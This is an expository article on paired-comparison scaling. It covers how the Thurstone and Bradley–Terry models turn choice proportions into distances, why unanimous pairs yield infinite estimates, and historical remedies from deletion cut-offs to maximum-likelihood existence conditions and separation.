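# The problem of extreme proportions in paired-comparison scaling and reward learning

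## How choice frequencies become distances, and why unanimity breaks the method

In a paired comparison, a person picks one of two options, such as the better of two handwriting samples or the sharper of two photographs. Researchers use paired comparisons to measure things for which no instrument exists. Picking the better of two things is easy, whereas marks out of ten mean different things to different people. A statistical model then converts many of these choices into a scale. The model gives each option a number, and the distance between two numbers represents how much more of the quality one option has. Psychologists worked out the method in the 1920s. Statisticians have since applied it to chess, food tasting and image quality, and developers of language models use it to train reward models, which are networks that score each response for quality.

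The method estimates the distance between two options from how much choosers disagree about them. When choosers compare the same two options many times, the proportion for an option is the share of comparisons in which they pick it. A proportion of .60 gives a short distance, .90 a longer one, and 1 an infinite one. Proportions of 0 and 1 are therefore extreme, and so is any proportion so close to them that the estimated distance depends mostly on a few answers. A pair is unanimous if every recorded comparison went the same way. Unanimous pairs are common in experiments, though presumably no experimenter believes that the two options, such as two photographs compared for sharpness, are infinitely far apart.

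### Confusion as a measure of distance

The psychologist Edward Thorndike used this reasoning before it was put into mathematical form. He built scales for handwriting and for children's drawings on the principle that two differences are equal if people notice them equally often. *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing* explains the principle with lines that differ by ten-thousandths of an inch. Even experts sometimes misjudge which of two such lines is longer, and they misjudge less often as the difference grows. The step from 10.0000 to 10.0001 inches counts as equal to the step from 10.0001 to 10.0002 because experts are right equally often about both. The principle works only if experts sometimes make mistakes. They would always be right about lines of 10, 20 and 40 inches, so the 10-inch difference between the first two would count as equal to the 20-inch difference between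 the last two.

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied a theory of where the mistakes come from. Each time someone looks at a handwriting sample, the sample makes a momentary impression of excellence, and the impression varies from one look to the next around a typical value. Someone who compares two samples picks whichever makes the higher impression at that moment. If the typical values lie close together, the weaker sample often comes out ahead by luck. If they lie far apart, it rarely does. The frequency of upsets therefore carries information about the distance. In general form:

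P(a over b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / s )

Here u(a) and u(b) are the scale values of the two options, and the gap is the difference between them. The noise scale s is the amount of random variation in the chooser's judgments. F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. To turn data into distances, an analyst substitutes the observed proportion for the probability and inverts F.

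The choice of F makes the model. In Thurstone's Case V, the simplest of five versions that he described, momentary impressions vary normally and with equal spread for every option. F is then the cumulative normal curve Φ, and the gap is the probit of the proportion p:

gap = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at their model in 1952 by another road. They gave each option a positive "worth" and made the probability of choosing a over b equal to the worth of a divided by the sum of the two worths. With the logarithm of worth as the scale value, F becomes the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the gap is the logit:

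gap = s · ln( p / (1 − p) )

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the same formula, in 1929, for chess. He also reports that the normal and logistic models give very similar results in applications. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, explain that the logistic model follows from Thurstone's account if the momentary impressions have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

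The choices alone can't determine the noise scale s, because doubling both s and every gap leaves every probability unchanged. The analyst therefore picks a unit. Thurstone used the spread of a single option's impressions, which multiplies the probit by √2. Tsukida and Gupta use the spread of the difference between two impressions, which removes that factor. Setting s to 1 gives the plain probits and logits below.

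A shared unit makes sense only if the noise is the same for every pair, and Thurstone doubted that it usually was. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he imagines three specimens, each one and a half times as ambiguous as the one before. Judges prefer the second to the first in 71 per cent of comparisons and the third to the second in 71 per cent, yet the upper gap is one and a half times the lower, because a proportion measures the gap relative to the noise. This dependence on noise is tolerable in the middle of the scale, where one can hope that the noise is roughly constant, but it becomes serious when the noise is very small.

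### Small changes near 1

Both inverse curves are nearly straight around .5 and rise steeply near 1. The last column of the table shows the logit multiplied by √3/π, which Tsukida and Gupta use to give the logistic curve the same variance as the normal one so that the two can be compared.

| Proportion | Probit gap | Logit gap | Logit gap at equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| .75 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
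| .90 | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.21 |
| .99 | 2.33 | 4.60 | 2.53 |
| .999 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 3.81 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In 1,000 comparisons of one pair, choosing an item 501 times instead of 500 increases the probit gap between the two items by 0.0025. Choosing it 999 times instead of 998 increases the gap by 0.21, about 85 times as much. On the logit scale, the second increase is more than 170 times the first. If the item is chosen all 1,000 times, the gap is infinite on both scales. One mistaken button press can therefore halve or double the reported odds near the top of the scale, while the same mistake near the middle would barely change them.

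Thurstone warned that observed proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable, and he weighted each one by the inverse square of its standard error. For 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the probit gap is about 0.13 at .55 and 0.37 at .99, so his formula gives the .55 pair roughly nine times the weight of the .99 pair. As the proportion approaches 1, the weight falls to zero and the distance goes to infinity, so the calculation has no sensible result for a unanimous pair. The early remedy was to leave such pairs out.

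The analyst's choice of curve also begins to matter here. The equal-variance logistic column lies a little below the probit column at .75 and .90 and a little above it at .99. At .999 the logistic gap is 23 per cent larger than the probit gap. Tsukida and Gupta call the discrepancy slight, and over most of the range it is. In the tails, however, the estimated gap depends on the choice of curve, and telling the two curves apart there takes a very large data set.

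### An example with three options

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, work through a toy experiment with three options and 30 comparisons of each pair. The counts are small enough to check by hand:

| Pair | Count | Proportion | Probit gap | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 over option 1 | 27 to 3 | .900 | 1.28 | 2.20 |
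| Option 3 over option 2 | 23 to 7 | .767 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| Option 3 over option 1 | 30 to 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The gaps in this table were recalculated because one of the printed distances is wrong. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk choose their unit so that a proportion of .75 corresponds to a distance of 1, which means multiplying the probit by 1.4826. For 23 out of 30 they print 1.0792, which is correct. For 27 out of 30 they print 2.719, but the formula gives 1.900. The printed figure is the distance for 29 out of 30. The error doesn't affect their argument, but it shows how much two answers matter at such high proportions, since going from 27 to 29 out of 30 increases the distance by 43 per cent.

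A common way to place all three options on one line is to use least squares to find the scale values whose differences come closest to the distances in the table. Because one of those distances is infinite, there is no closest fit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say that infinity is certainly the wrong estimate, but that the thirty answers are not enough to determine the right one.

The other two pairs, though, give some indirect evidence, because together they connect option 1 with option 3. If distances add up along a line, the gap from 1 to 3 should be about 1.28 + 0.73 = 2.01. Under the normal model, a gap of that size gives option 3 a 97.8 per cent chance of winning any one comparison and about a 51 per cent chance of winning all thirty. Under the logistic model, the gap is 3.39 and the chance of winning all thirty is about 37 per cent. An ordinary gap would therefore produce the unanimous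 result in about every second or third repetition of the experiment.

### What thirty out of thirty establishes

The unanimous count does rule some things out. Let p be the true probability that a chooser prefers option 3 to option 1. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of thirty wins in thirty is p³⁰. A small p makes that result very unlikely, and the conventional place to draw the line is where the chance drops to 5 per cent:

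p³⁰ = .05, so p = .05^(1/30) ≈ .905

The value .905 is a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound, because any lower probability would produce a unanimous result less than one time in twenty. The inverse curves convert this bound to a minimum gap of about 1.31 probit units or 2.25 logit units, which is only slightly more than the point estimate for the pair that split 27 to 3. Thirty choices out of thirty are good evidence that option 3 lies well above option 1, but they do little to show that the distance is unusually large.

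When all thirty answers agree, the likelihood has no maximum at any finite gap, because the chance of a unanimous result keeps rising as the gap grows. That chance is 96 per cent at a probit gap of 3 and 99.9 per cent at 4, so no analysis of these thirty answers alone could distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 40. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk plot this likelihood for 5, 10 and 30 observers. In each case it rises and then levels off, and small gaps have a higher likelihood when there are fewer observers.

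More comparisons raise the lower bound, but slowly. Four unanimous answers give a bound of .473, which is too low to establish even the order of the two options at this level of confidence. Five give .549, barely above chance. A hundred give .970, or a probit gap of 1.89, and a thousand give a gap of 2.75.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent and have the same probability. If ten people answer the same question three times each, their thirty answers probably contain less information than thirty answers from thirty people, so the true bound is lower. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk list this dependence among the factors their model leaves out.

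### Four sources of a unanimous pair

A proportion of 1 can arise in quite different ways, and the count by itself does not reveal which of them is at work.

The least troubling cause of unanimity is too few observations. If choosers prefer an option 90 per cent of the time, it will win every comparison in 59 per cent of experiments with five comparisons, 35 per cent of those with ten, and 4 per cent of those with thirty. More comparisons would eventually produce a dissenting choice and make the estimated distance between the options finite.

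A pair with only one label is the limiting case. Its proportion must be 0 or 1, even if the two options are identical and the chooser flipped a coin. The lower bound from a single answer is .05, which excludes almost nothing. Any conclusion about the size of the gap between the two options must come from other pairs or from assumptions.

Sometimes the probability really is close to 1. If choosers prefer one option 999 times in 1,000, thirty comparisons come out unanimous 97 per cent of the time, and the experimenter needs about a thousand comparisons, on average, to see one exception. The gap is finite, 3.09 as a probit, and an experimenter could estimate it with enough comparisons. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk find their method especially unreliable once the gap between neighbouring options exceeds two of their units, a proportion of about .91, and they advise experimenters to compare options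 similar enough that people sometimes confuse them.

Finally, the chooser may have no noise. A good laboratory balance will show that 101 grams is heavier than 100 grams thirty times out of thirty, and it will do the same with 200 grams and 100. In the formula, s is zero and any positive gap gives a probability of 1. Such choices show which option ranks higher but not by how much, and repeating them does not help. Thurstone came close to this case in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he restated Weber's law, the rule that two stimuli must differ by a constant ratio for people to tell them apart in a given share of attempts. He excluded shares of 0 and 100 per cent from the definition and remarked that the law could not exist if discrimination were perfect. As he says in the same paper, his own law of comparative judgment also deals with the magnitudes of errors of judgment, so it cannot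 be used to measure distances when the chooser makes no errors.

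## 1927 to the 1950s: leaving unanimous pairs out

Thurstone's method for turning a table of proportions into a scale needed only a table of the normal curve and some addition, but it failed if even one pair was unanimous. For decades, researchers usually deleted any such pair and estimated the gap between its two items from the remaining pairs.

### Averaging the columns

Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* used the procedure in 1927 to measure how seriously people regard various crimes. He paired 19 offences in all 171 possible ways, and 266 students at the University of Chicago underlined the more serious offence in each pair. He put the proportions in a square table with a row and a column for every offence. The column for forgery, for example, shows that 75.4 per cent of the students thought it worse than bootlegging. Thurstone then replaced each proportion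 with its probit and averaged each column to get the offence's scale value, with vagrancy as the arbitrary zero.

The gap between two offences therefore depends on their direct comparison and on how each fared against all the others. Compared directly, homicide was thought worse than rape by 56 per cent of the students, but rape still came out at the top of the scale because it did better against the remaining offences. Thurstone acknowledged that the reversal might be due to unreliable data.

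An average can't absorb an infinite entry. Here is the probit table for the three-option experiment from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, in which option 3 beat option 1 in all thirty comparisons:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against option 1 | 0 | 1.28 | +∞ |
| Against option 2 | −1.28 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Against option 3 | −∞ | −0.73 | 0 |
| Column average | −∞ | 0.18 | +∞ |

The infinite cell makes all three gaps unusable. Option 2 is now infinitely far from both of its neighbours, even though the counts of 27 to 3 and 23 to 7 give usable distances. The problem can be worse in longer series, where an option in the middle may beat one rival every time and lose to another every time. Its column then contains both +∞ and −∞ and has no average.

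Thurstone's paper on crimes gives no rule for proportions of 0 and 1, and he may not have needed one. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, observes that Thurstone and several later researchers seem to have had no unanimous pairs, and suspects that this is partly because some respondents answered by mistake. In a sample of 266, if one student underlines the wrong word, a probit that would have been infinite becomes 2.67. The psychologist Clyde Coombs published a similar study in 1967, and his proportions imply that 2 per cent of his respondents thought murder less serious than receiving stolen goods. Trynes doubts the validity of scale values that may depend on such mistakes.

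### The cut-offs

Pairs that are almost unanimous cause trouble too, because of the large sampling error that Thurstone had warned about. For N judgments the standard error of the probit is approximately

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N ) / φ(z)

where z is the probit of p and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. As p approaches 1, the numerator shrinks, but the height of the curve shrinks faster, so the error grows. With 100 judges it is 0.28 at a proportion of .977, more than twice its value at .50.

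Column averaging does not account for this. If an analyst replaced the infinite cell in the table above with a finite number D, the averages would put options 1 and 3 at a distance of two-thirds of D plus one-third of 2.01, where 2.01 is the distance between them by way of option 2. D, the least trustworthy number in the table, would get twice the weight of the other evidence.

Thurstone's weighting formula would have dealt with the near-unanimous pairs, but it required a great deal of hand calculation, and Kate Hevner, who compared three scaling methods at the University of Chicago, called weighting extremely laborious. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), she dropped every proportion of .97 or above and .03 or below, and weighted the rest equally. Thurstone's formula would give a pair at .97 about a quarter of the weight of an evenly split pair, whereas Hevner's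 rule excludes it and gives full weight to a pair just inside the limit.

Textbooks later made such limits standard. J. P. Guilford's *Psychometric Methods* (1954) recommended leaving out proportions beyond .977 and .023, which correspond to probits of 2 and −2. Allen Edwards, in *Techniques of Attitude Scale Construction* (1957), tied the limit to sample size. He thought that analysts with about 200 or more judges might use proportions as extreme as .99 and .01, but that with fewer judges it was probably better to disregard anything beyond .98 and .02. The probit of .99 among 200 judges has a standard error of 0.26, roughly the same as the 0.29 for .98 among 100 judges, because both proportions correspond to two dissenting judges.

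A cut-off also introduces a bias, because chance affects which pairs survive it. Suppose 100 judges compare a pair whose true gap is 2 probits. Under Guilford's rule, the analyst keeps the pair only if at most 97 of them agree. In about 60 per cent of samples more than 97 agree, and the pair drops out. In the rest it stays in, but its estimated gap is too small, at most 1.88 probits (the probit of .97). In later simulations, omission did shrink the scale.

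### Mosteller's proof and the neighbouring columns

Column averaging began as a convenient recipe. The statistician Frederick Mosteller gave it a justification: Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, proved that the averages are the least-squares solution. Let d(i,j) be the observed probit for option i over option j, and let x(i) be the scale value of option i. Least squares picks the scale values that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of

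( d(i,j) − (x(i) − x(j)) )²

Setting the derivative with respect to x(i) to zero gives one equation for each of the n options:

n·x(i) − Σ x(j) = Σ d(i,j)

Both sums run over all n options. Only differences between scale values matter, so the analyst can make the values sum to zero. The second term then disappears, and x(i) is the average of the n probits in its column.

The proof assumes that every cell contains a usable number. Mosteller called the solution "not entirely satisfactory" because comparisons between extreme stimuli put very large numbers in the table. He described the customary workaround, in which the analyst deletes probits beyond about 2 and arranges the columns in approximate order. For each pair of neighbouring columns, the analyst then averages the differences across the rows where both columns still have an entry. This average is the distance between the two options,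 and adding up the distances gives the scale.

Hevner had already built a scale this way from 370 people's judgments of twenty handwriting specimens, using nineteen tables, one for each pair of adjacent specimens. The scale ran from 0 to 7.69 in units of a single specimen's spread, a range of about 5.4 probits. If the model holds over that distance, a judge would prefer the worst specimen to the best less than once in 30 million comparisons, which is too rare for any experiment to check directly.

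The same people also ranked the specimens, and their rankings show how little a direct comparison can add when two specimens are far apart. Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), found that none of the 370 had placed specimen 20 above specimen 1. If the rankings are independent, the gap is above roughly 2.4 probits with 95 per cent confidence, but the result sets no upper limit. A more exact estimate has to come from comparisons involving the specimens in between.

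Hevner tested her scale by using it to predict the proportions in her data, and the predictions were off by .024 on average. This supports the short distances well but the long ones only weakly. A gap of 3 probits predicts a proportion of .9987 and a gap of 5 predicts .9999997, so an error of 2 probits at long range would hardly change the test result.

### Solving an incomplete table

Comparing neighbouring columns wastes data because it ignores any row in which one of the two entries is missing. In the mid-1950s, J. H. Morrissey and Harold Gulliksen published more general solutions for incomplete tables. Gulliksen's *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (1955) gives two reasons for such a solution. Researchers with many stimuli could shorten their experiments by skipping some pairs, and they could use stimuli so far apart that many judgments are unanimous.

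Kaiser and Serlin, in *Contributions to the Method of Paired Comparisons* (1978), set out Gulliksen's equations. They resemble Mosteller's, except that each sum covers only the pairs that the analyst has kept. If option i remains paired with n(i) other options, then

n(i)·x(i) − Σ x(j) = Σ d(i,j)

where j runs over those n(i) options. For the three-option experiment without its unanimous pair, the equations are:

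x(1) − x(2) = −1.28

2·x(2) − x(1) − x(3) = 1.28 − 0.73

x(3) − x(2) = 0.73

The middle equation follows from the other two, so the analyst has to fix one value. Setting option 1 at zero places option 2 at 1.28 and option 3 at 2.01. The previously infinite distance between options 1 and 3 is now 2.01, the same sum of two steps that gave thirty wins out of thirty roughly an even chance.

Kaiser and Serlin also prove that the equations have a unique solution, apart from the choice of zero, if and only if the retained pairs link every option to every other, directly or through intermediate options. Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, analyses the same method in terms of graphs, with options as points and retained pairs as lines between them. In these terms, the graph must be connected. This is a weak requirement, since nineteen well-chosen pairs out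 of a possible 190 are enough to link twenty options. In Kaiser and Serlin's example, twelve American football teams had played only 24 of their 66 possible games, and the equations still gave every team a rating.

The condition can fail, for example, when an experiment compares two sharp photographs and two very blurred ones. Suppose people sometimes confuse the two photographs within each group but always prefer a sharp photograph to a blurred one. Once the analyst deletes the four unanimous pairs, no comparison links the two groups. The equations fix the distance within each group, but they hold equally well if both sharp photographs move up the scale by 1 probit or by 100. To fix the distance between the groups, the experimenter needs photographs of intermediate sharpness that people sometimes confuse with the sharp ones and sometimes with the blurred ones, or a chain of such photographs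 in which each overlaps with the next. More judgments of the original four might also help, but only if someone eventually preferred a blurred photograph to a sharp one.

Meeting the condition doesn't make the result reliable. Kaiser and Serlin point out that with the minimum number of links, the scale values reproduce every retained distance exactly, so the fit looks perfect when there is the least data to test it. In the three-option solution, for example, two links join the three options, leaving no third distance to check them against. Similarly, in the football example, the University of Southern California had played only one of the twelve teams, and won. Adding it improves the overall measure of fit, although its rating, exactly one point above that team's, is based on a single game.

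### The method on real data

In Trynes's study, students and army personnel in New Zealand compared ten crimes, and Trynes kept the answers of 77 participants. Sixteen of the 45 pairs were unanimous, so Trynes used the neighbouring-column method as Edwards's textbook describes it. Unlike Edwards, Trynes kept the pairs that were one answer short of unanimity.

All 77 respondents thought murder more serious than each of eight other crimes. They disagreed only when comparing it with rape, where 70 chose murder and 7 chose rape. With the unanimous pairs left out, this was the only comparison linking murder to the rest of the scale, and it put murder 1.34 probits above rape. If two of the seven had chosen murder instead, the distance would have been 1.51, and murder would have moved up by the same amount relative to all nine crimes.

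The scale also put murder 1.72 probits above manslaughter. Under the normal model, a gap of that size gives each respondent a 95.7 per cent chance of choosing murder over manslaughter. The chance that 77 independent respondents would all choose murder is then about 3 per cent, yet all 77 did. These unanimous answers, which the method left out, were evidence that the gap was larger than 1.72.

Trynes could not complete the scale for two subgroups. Among the female students, no row had entries for both theft and burglary. Each crime's own row contains a zero for itself, so the women must have been unanimous about theft and burglary, and no other crime can have divided them against both. Trynes could place the crimes up to theft but could not connect the more serious ones to them. Among the male soldiers, murder could not be linked to the other crimes. Gulliksen's equations can sometimes connect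 the two parts of such a scale indirectly, but only if respondents disagreed about some pair with one crime in each part. Respondents who are unanimous even about neighbouring crimes are unlikely to disagree about crimes farther apart.

### The evidence that omission throws away

In the three-option experiment the loss is less obvious, because the omitted result fits the solution. But the estimated gap of 2.01 between options 1 and 3 comes from two distances that each rest on thirty answers. Its standard error is about 0.40, which gives a rough 95 per cent range of 1.2 to 2.8. Thirty wins out of thirty would have a chance of about 3 per cent if the gap were 1.2, and more than 90 per cent if it were 2.8. The unanimous result therefore favours the upper part of the range quite strongly. Omitting it gives the same estimate and range as if nobody had compared the two options.

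An analyst can reasonably refuse to treat thirty out of thirty as an infinite distance without ignoring the thirty answers. Mosteller came close to a method that would have kept them. He remarked that an analyst really wants the scale to reproduce the original proportions, and suggested minimizing the squared differences between observed and predicted proportions, or between transformed versions of them. A unanimous pair causes no difficulty under this criterion. A gap of 2.01, for example, predicts a proportion of .978, which is only .022 below the observed proportion of 1.

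Mosteller tried this and found that the results differed too little from those of the usual method to be worth pursuing. In the three-option experiment, minimizing the squared differences between the plain proportions moves the gap between options 1 and 3 only from 2.01 to about 2.05. The criterion gives an error of .022 the same weight anywhere between 0 and 1, but near 1 a change of that size can raise the chance of a unanimous result from even to almost certain.

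## 1929 to 2025: when maximum likelihood gives no finite answer

Maximum likelihood chooses the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. Zermelo used it in 1929, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, calls it the standard approach. Unlike column averaging, it never converts a single proportion into a distance, so the analyst can leave unanimous pairs in the data, and these pairs often get finite gaps. In some data sets, though, one or more gaps still go to infinity. Whether this happens depends only on which options have beaten which.

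### One fit for all the pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, option i beats option j with probability σ(u(i) − u(j)), where σ is the logistic curve and u(i) and u(j) are the scale values. Let w(i,j) be the number of times i beat j. If the choices are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor for every ordered pair:

L = Π σ(u(i) − u(j))^w(i,j)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For the three-option experiment, in which option 3 beat option 1 by 30 to 0, setting option 1 at zero gives

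log L = 27 ln σ(u2) + 3 ln σ(−u2) + 23 ln σ(u3 − u2) + 7 ln σ(u2 − u3) + 30 ln σ(u3)

The maximum is at u2 = 2.47 and u3 = 3.79 logits.

The last term of log L comes from the unanimous pair, and it always increases as option 3's value rises. The other two pairs alone would put option 3 at 3.39, where the last term is about −1. Since the term can't exceed zero, raising option 3 further can increase it by only about 1. But option 3 lost seven comparisons to option 2, so once it is far above option 2, each extra logit between them lowers log L by about 7. The fitted value is where the gains and losses balance.

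The fitted values predict 29.3 wins in 30 for option 3 over option 1, and they slightly overstate the other two majorities, at 27.7 and 23.7. Including the unanimous pair increases the gap between options 1 and 3 from 3.39 to 3.79. The standard error of this gap is about 0.68, so the rough 95 per cent range still runs from 2.5 to 5.1.

### The condition for a finite answer

Zermelo and, independently, Lester Ford in 1957 found the condition under which maximum likelihood gives a finite answer. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an equivalent statement in terms of a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for every comparison. The condition holds if the graph is strongly connected, meaning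 that arrows lead from any option to any other, directly or through intermediate options.

In the three-option experiment, option 1 never beat option 3, but it beat option 2 three times, and option 2 beat option 3 seven times. The arrows therefore lead from 1 to 3 through 2.

This requirement is weaker than the one for deleting unanimous pairs, which needs divided pairs to link all the options. Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, B beats C in all ten of theirs, and C beats A in all ten of theirs. Deletion would leave no data. Maximum likelihood gives all three options the same value, because each has won ten of its twenty comparisons. This answer is finite but fits badly, because it predicts an even split for three pairs that each went 10 to 0.

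The two sharp and two blurred photographs fail both requirements, since no blurred photograph beat a sharp one. Trynes's data on crimes nearly fail. The only answers that placed another crime above murder came from the seven respondents who thought rape more serious. Without those seven answers, maximum likelihood would put murder infinitely far above the other nine crimes.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no option in group B has ever beaten one in group A. Raising the value of every option in A by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every recorded result between the groups more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps increasing as the groups move apart, and no finite set of values maximizes it. If the two groups have never been compared, the shift doesn't change the likelihood, so the data don't determine the distance between them.

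The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds, and let D be the distance between the highest and lowest of n options. At least one of the n − 1 gaps between adjacent options must be D/(n − 1) or longer. By the condition, some option below that gap has beaten one above it, and the model gives that result a probability of at most σ(−D/(n − 1)). As D grows, this probability goes to zero, and so does the likelihood, because no other factor in the product can exceed 1. The maximum must therefore lie at a finite distance. It is also unique, because log L is strictly concave along every change that alters a gap between compared options.

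Little of this depends on the logistic curve. Yan notes that Thurstone's model also has no finite estimate when the condition fails. Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and Mihálykó (2023) extended Ford's result to every noise distribution whose density has a strictly concave logarithm, a class that includes the normal and the logistic.

### When one option never wins

The three-option experiment meets the condition only because option 1 won three times. The table shows what happens to the fit if some of those wins go to option 2 instead, with everything else unchanged:

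| Option 1's wins over option 2 | Option 2 above option 1 | Option 3 above option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.47 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| 1 | 3.64 | 4.87 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

In the last row, option 1 has lost all 60 of its comparisons. Suppose that options 2 and 3 stay 1.19 logits apart, the best value for their 23 to 7 result, while option 1 moves down the scale:

| Option 1 below option 2 (logits) | Probability that option 1 loses all 60 | log L |
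|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | −21.317 |
| 4 | 49% | −17.009 |
| 6 | 91% | −16.395 |
| 8 | 98.7% | −16.311 |
| 10 | 99.8% | −16.300 |

The log-likelihood rises at every step towards −16.298 but never reaches it. In *Analysis of Thurstone-Motivated Models in the Case of Non-Evaluable Data*, Kovács, Orbán-Mihálykó and Mihálykó (2025) call the limit of the scale values an optimal limit point. Here, option 1 is at minus infinity and options 2 and 3 keep their ordinary distance, so the data still measure one of the three gaps.

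Because option 1's estimate falls without limit, the gap a program reports for the same data depends on when it stops. Newton's method, a common algorithm for logistic regression, lowers the estimate by about one logit per step once the gap is large. If the program stops when a step adds less than 0.0001 to log L, it reports a gap of about 14 logits between options 1 and 2. If the threshold is 0.00000001, it reports about 23. The printed standard error is more than 100 logits, which is a useful warning.

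Ford's own algorithm behaves differently. It works with worths, the exponentials of the scale values, and in each round it recalculates them by the formula

worth(i) = wins(i) / Σ n(i,j) / (worth(i) + worth(j))

where the sum runs over i's opponents and n(i,j) is the number of comparisons between i and j. An option with no wins gets a worth of zero in the first round, so its scale value is minus infinity immediately. If every option has at least one win but the condition still fails, the worths drift apart very slowly. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, remark that when an iterative procedure reaches its limit on the number of rounds, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist.

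Maximum likelihood therefore avoids the problem of zeros and ones only if the data are strongly connected. It can then handle many unanimous pairs, unlike least squares on probits. It gives no finite estimate in the simplest case, two options and a unanimous result. A reader could easily overlook the need for strongly connected data after a tutorial such as Tsukida and Gupta's, which presents least squares, maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation as three ways to fit the same models.

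### Separation

The same failure occurs in logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the weights are the scale values. The measurements for each comparison are +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. In 1984, Adelin Albert and J. A. Anderson worked out when such a regression has finite estimates, and Butler and Whelan applied that result to paired comparisons.

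Their test is to look for values that put no winner below the option it beat. Under complete separation, some set of values puts every winner strictly above the loser, and multiplying those values by a large enough constant brings the likelihood as close to 1 as one likes. Kovács and colleagues give an example with only three answers: option 1 beats options 2 and 3, and option 2 beats option 3. The ranking is obvious, but the estimated gap between every pair of options is infinite.

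In quasi-complete separation, some compared options must have equal values but others can differ. In the altered experiment, for example, options 2 and 3 have beaten each other and so must have equal values, while option 1's value can be lower. If the only values that pass the test are equal for every option, the data overlap and all the estimates are finite. This happens in the original experiment, where option 1 has three wins.

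### Sorting the pairs

An infinite estimate for one gap leaves the other estimates usable, provided the analyst knows which gaps are infinite. Butler and Whelan identify these gaps before fitting the model. They draw arrows from winners to losers and check, for each pair of options, whether a chain of wins leads from one to the other. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm does this for t options in time proportional to t³.

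| Chains of wins between i and j | Fitted odds |
|---|---|
| In both directions | finite |
| Only from i to j | infinite in favour of i |
| In neither direction | undetermined |

The analyst then removes the comparisons with infinite odds and fits the rest. Two options belong to the same group if chains connect them in both directions, and ordinary maximum likelihood gives finite gaps within each group.

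In one of Butler and Whelan's examples, teams a and b play twice and win once each, and so do c and d. Team a also beats c in their only game. Every team has both a win and a loss, so a check for undefeated and winless teams would miss the problem, which is that no chain of wins leads from c or d back to a or b. The fitted odds are even within each pair and infinite in favor of a and b over c and d. Under the fit, b is certain to beat c and d, although it has played neither, because a beat c once.

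A single result is very weak evidence that an outcome is certain. The classification describes what maximum likelihood does with the data, and is best read as a list of gaps the data cannot measure. One win for c or d over a or b would make every gap finite.

The odds between two options can be undetermined when the options have only opponents in common. If options 1 and 2 have never met and each has beaten option 3 every time, any gap between them fits the data equally well, including an infinite one. Kovács and colleagues use the groups and the links between them to identify the pairs most worth comparing next.

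Adding parameters to the model can make separation worse. When Butler and Whelan reanalyse the same five games with one added parameter for home advantage, the separation goes from quasi-complete to complete, and all five results get a fitted probability of 1. The home team won both games between a and b and both between c and d, so an overwhelming home advantage explains those four results. An even larger difference in strength explains a's away win over c.

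Sports schedules regularly produce data with no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Yan cites the National Football League's 2007 and 2008 seasons, in which each of the 32 teams met only 13 others. The New England Patriots won all 16 regular-season games in 2007, and the Detroit Lions lost all 16 in 2008. In college basketball, according to *Paired Comparison*, some teams play six or more games before their first win or first loss, so forecasters need prior information to get finite estimates for them early in the season.

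### How likely a finite estimate is

Whether the condition holds depends partly on chance. If the fitted values for the three-option experiment were the true ones, option 1 would lose all 60 of its comparisons in about 4.5 per cent of repetitions, even with 30 comparisons of each pair. Maximum likelihood would give no finite answer in those repetitions.

A general formula appears in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Let κ be the ratio of the largest worth to the smallest, and let m be the smallest number of comparisons for any compared pair. If the comparisons link all n options, the probability of a finite estimate is at least

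1 − n(n − 1) · ( κ / (1 + κ) )^m

This goes to 1 as m grows, but slowly if κ is large. In the three-option experiment κ is about 44, and the formula guarantees a 95 per cent chance only from about 215 comparisons per pair. With 30 comparisons per pair the true chance is already above 95 per cent, but the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The formula gives such low values because it requires every compared pair to be divided, and strong connection requires much less.

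More options can make up for few comparisons per pair. In *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, Simons and Yao (1999) let the number of options grow while each pair is compared the same fixed number of times. Each new option adds a value to estimate, but also comparisons with all the existing options. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values and have approximately normal errors, provided that the largest ratio of worths doesn't grow too fast. *Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Yang and Xu, 2012) extends the result to designs in which many pairs are never compared, under a condition on how sparse the comparisons are.

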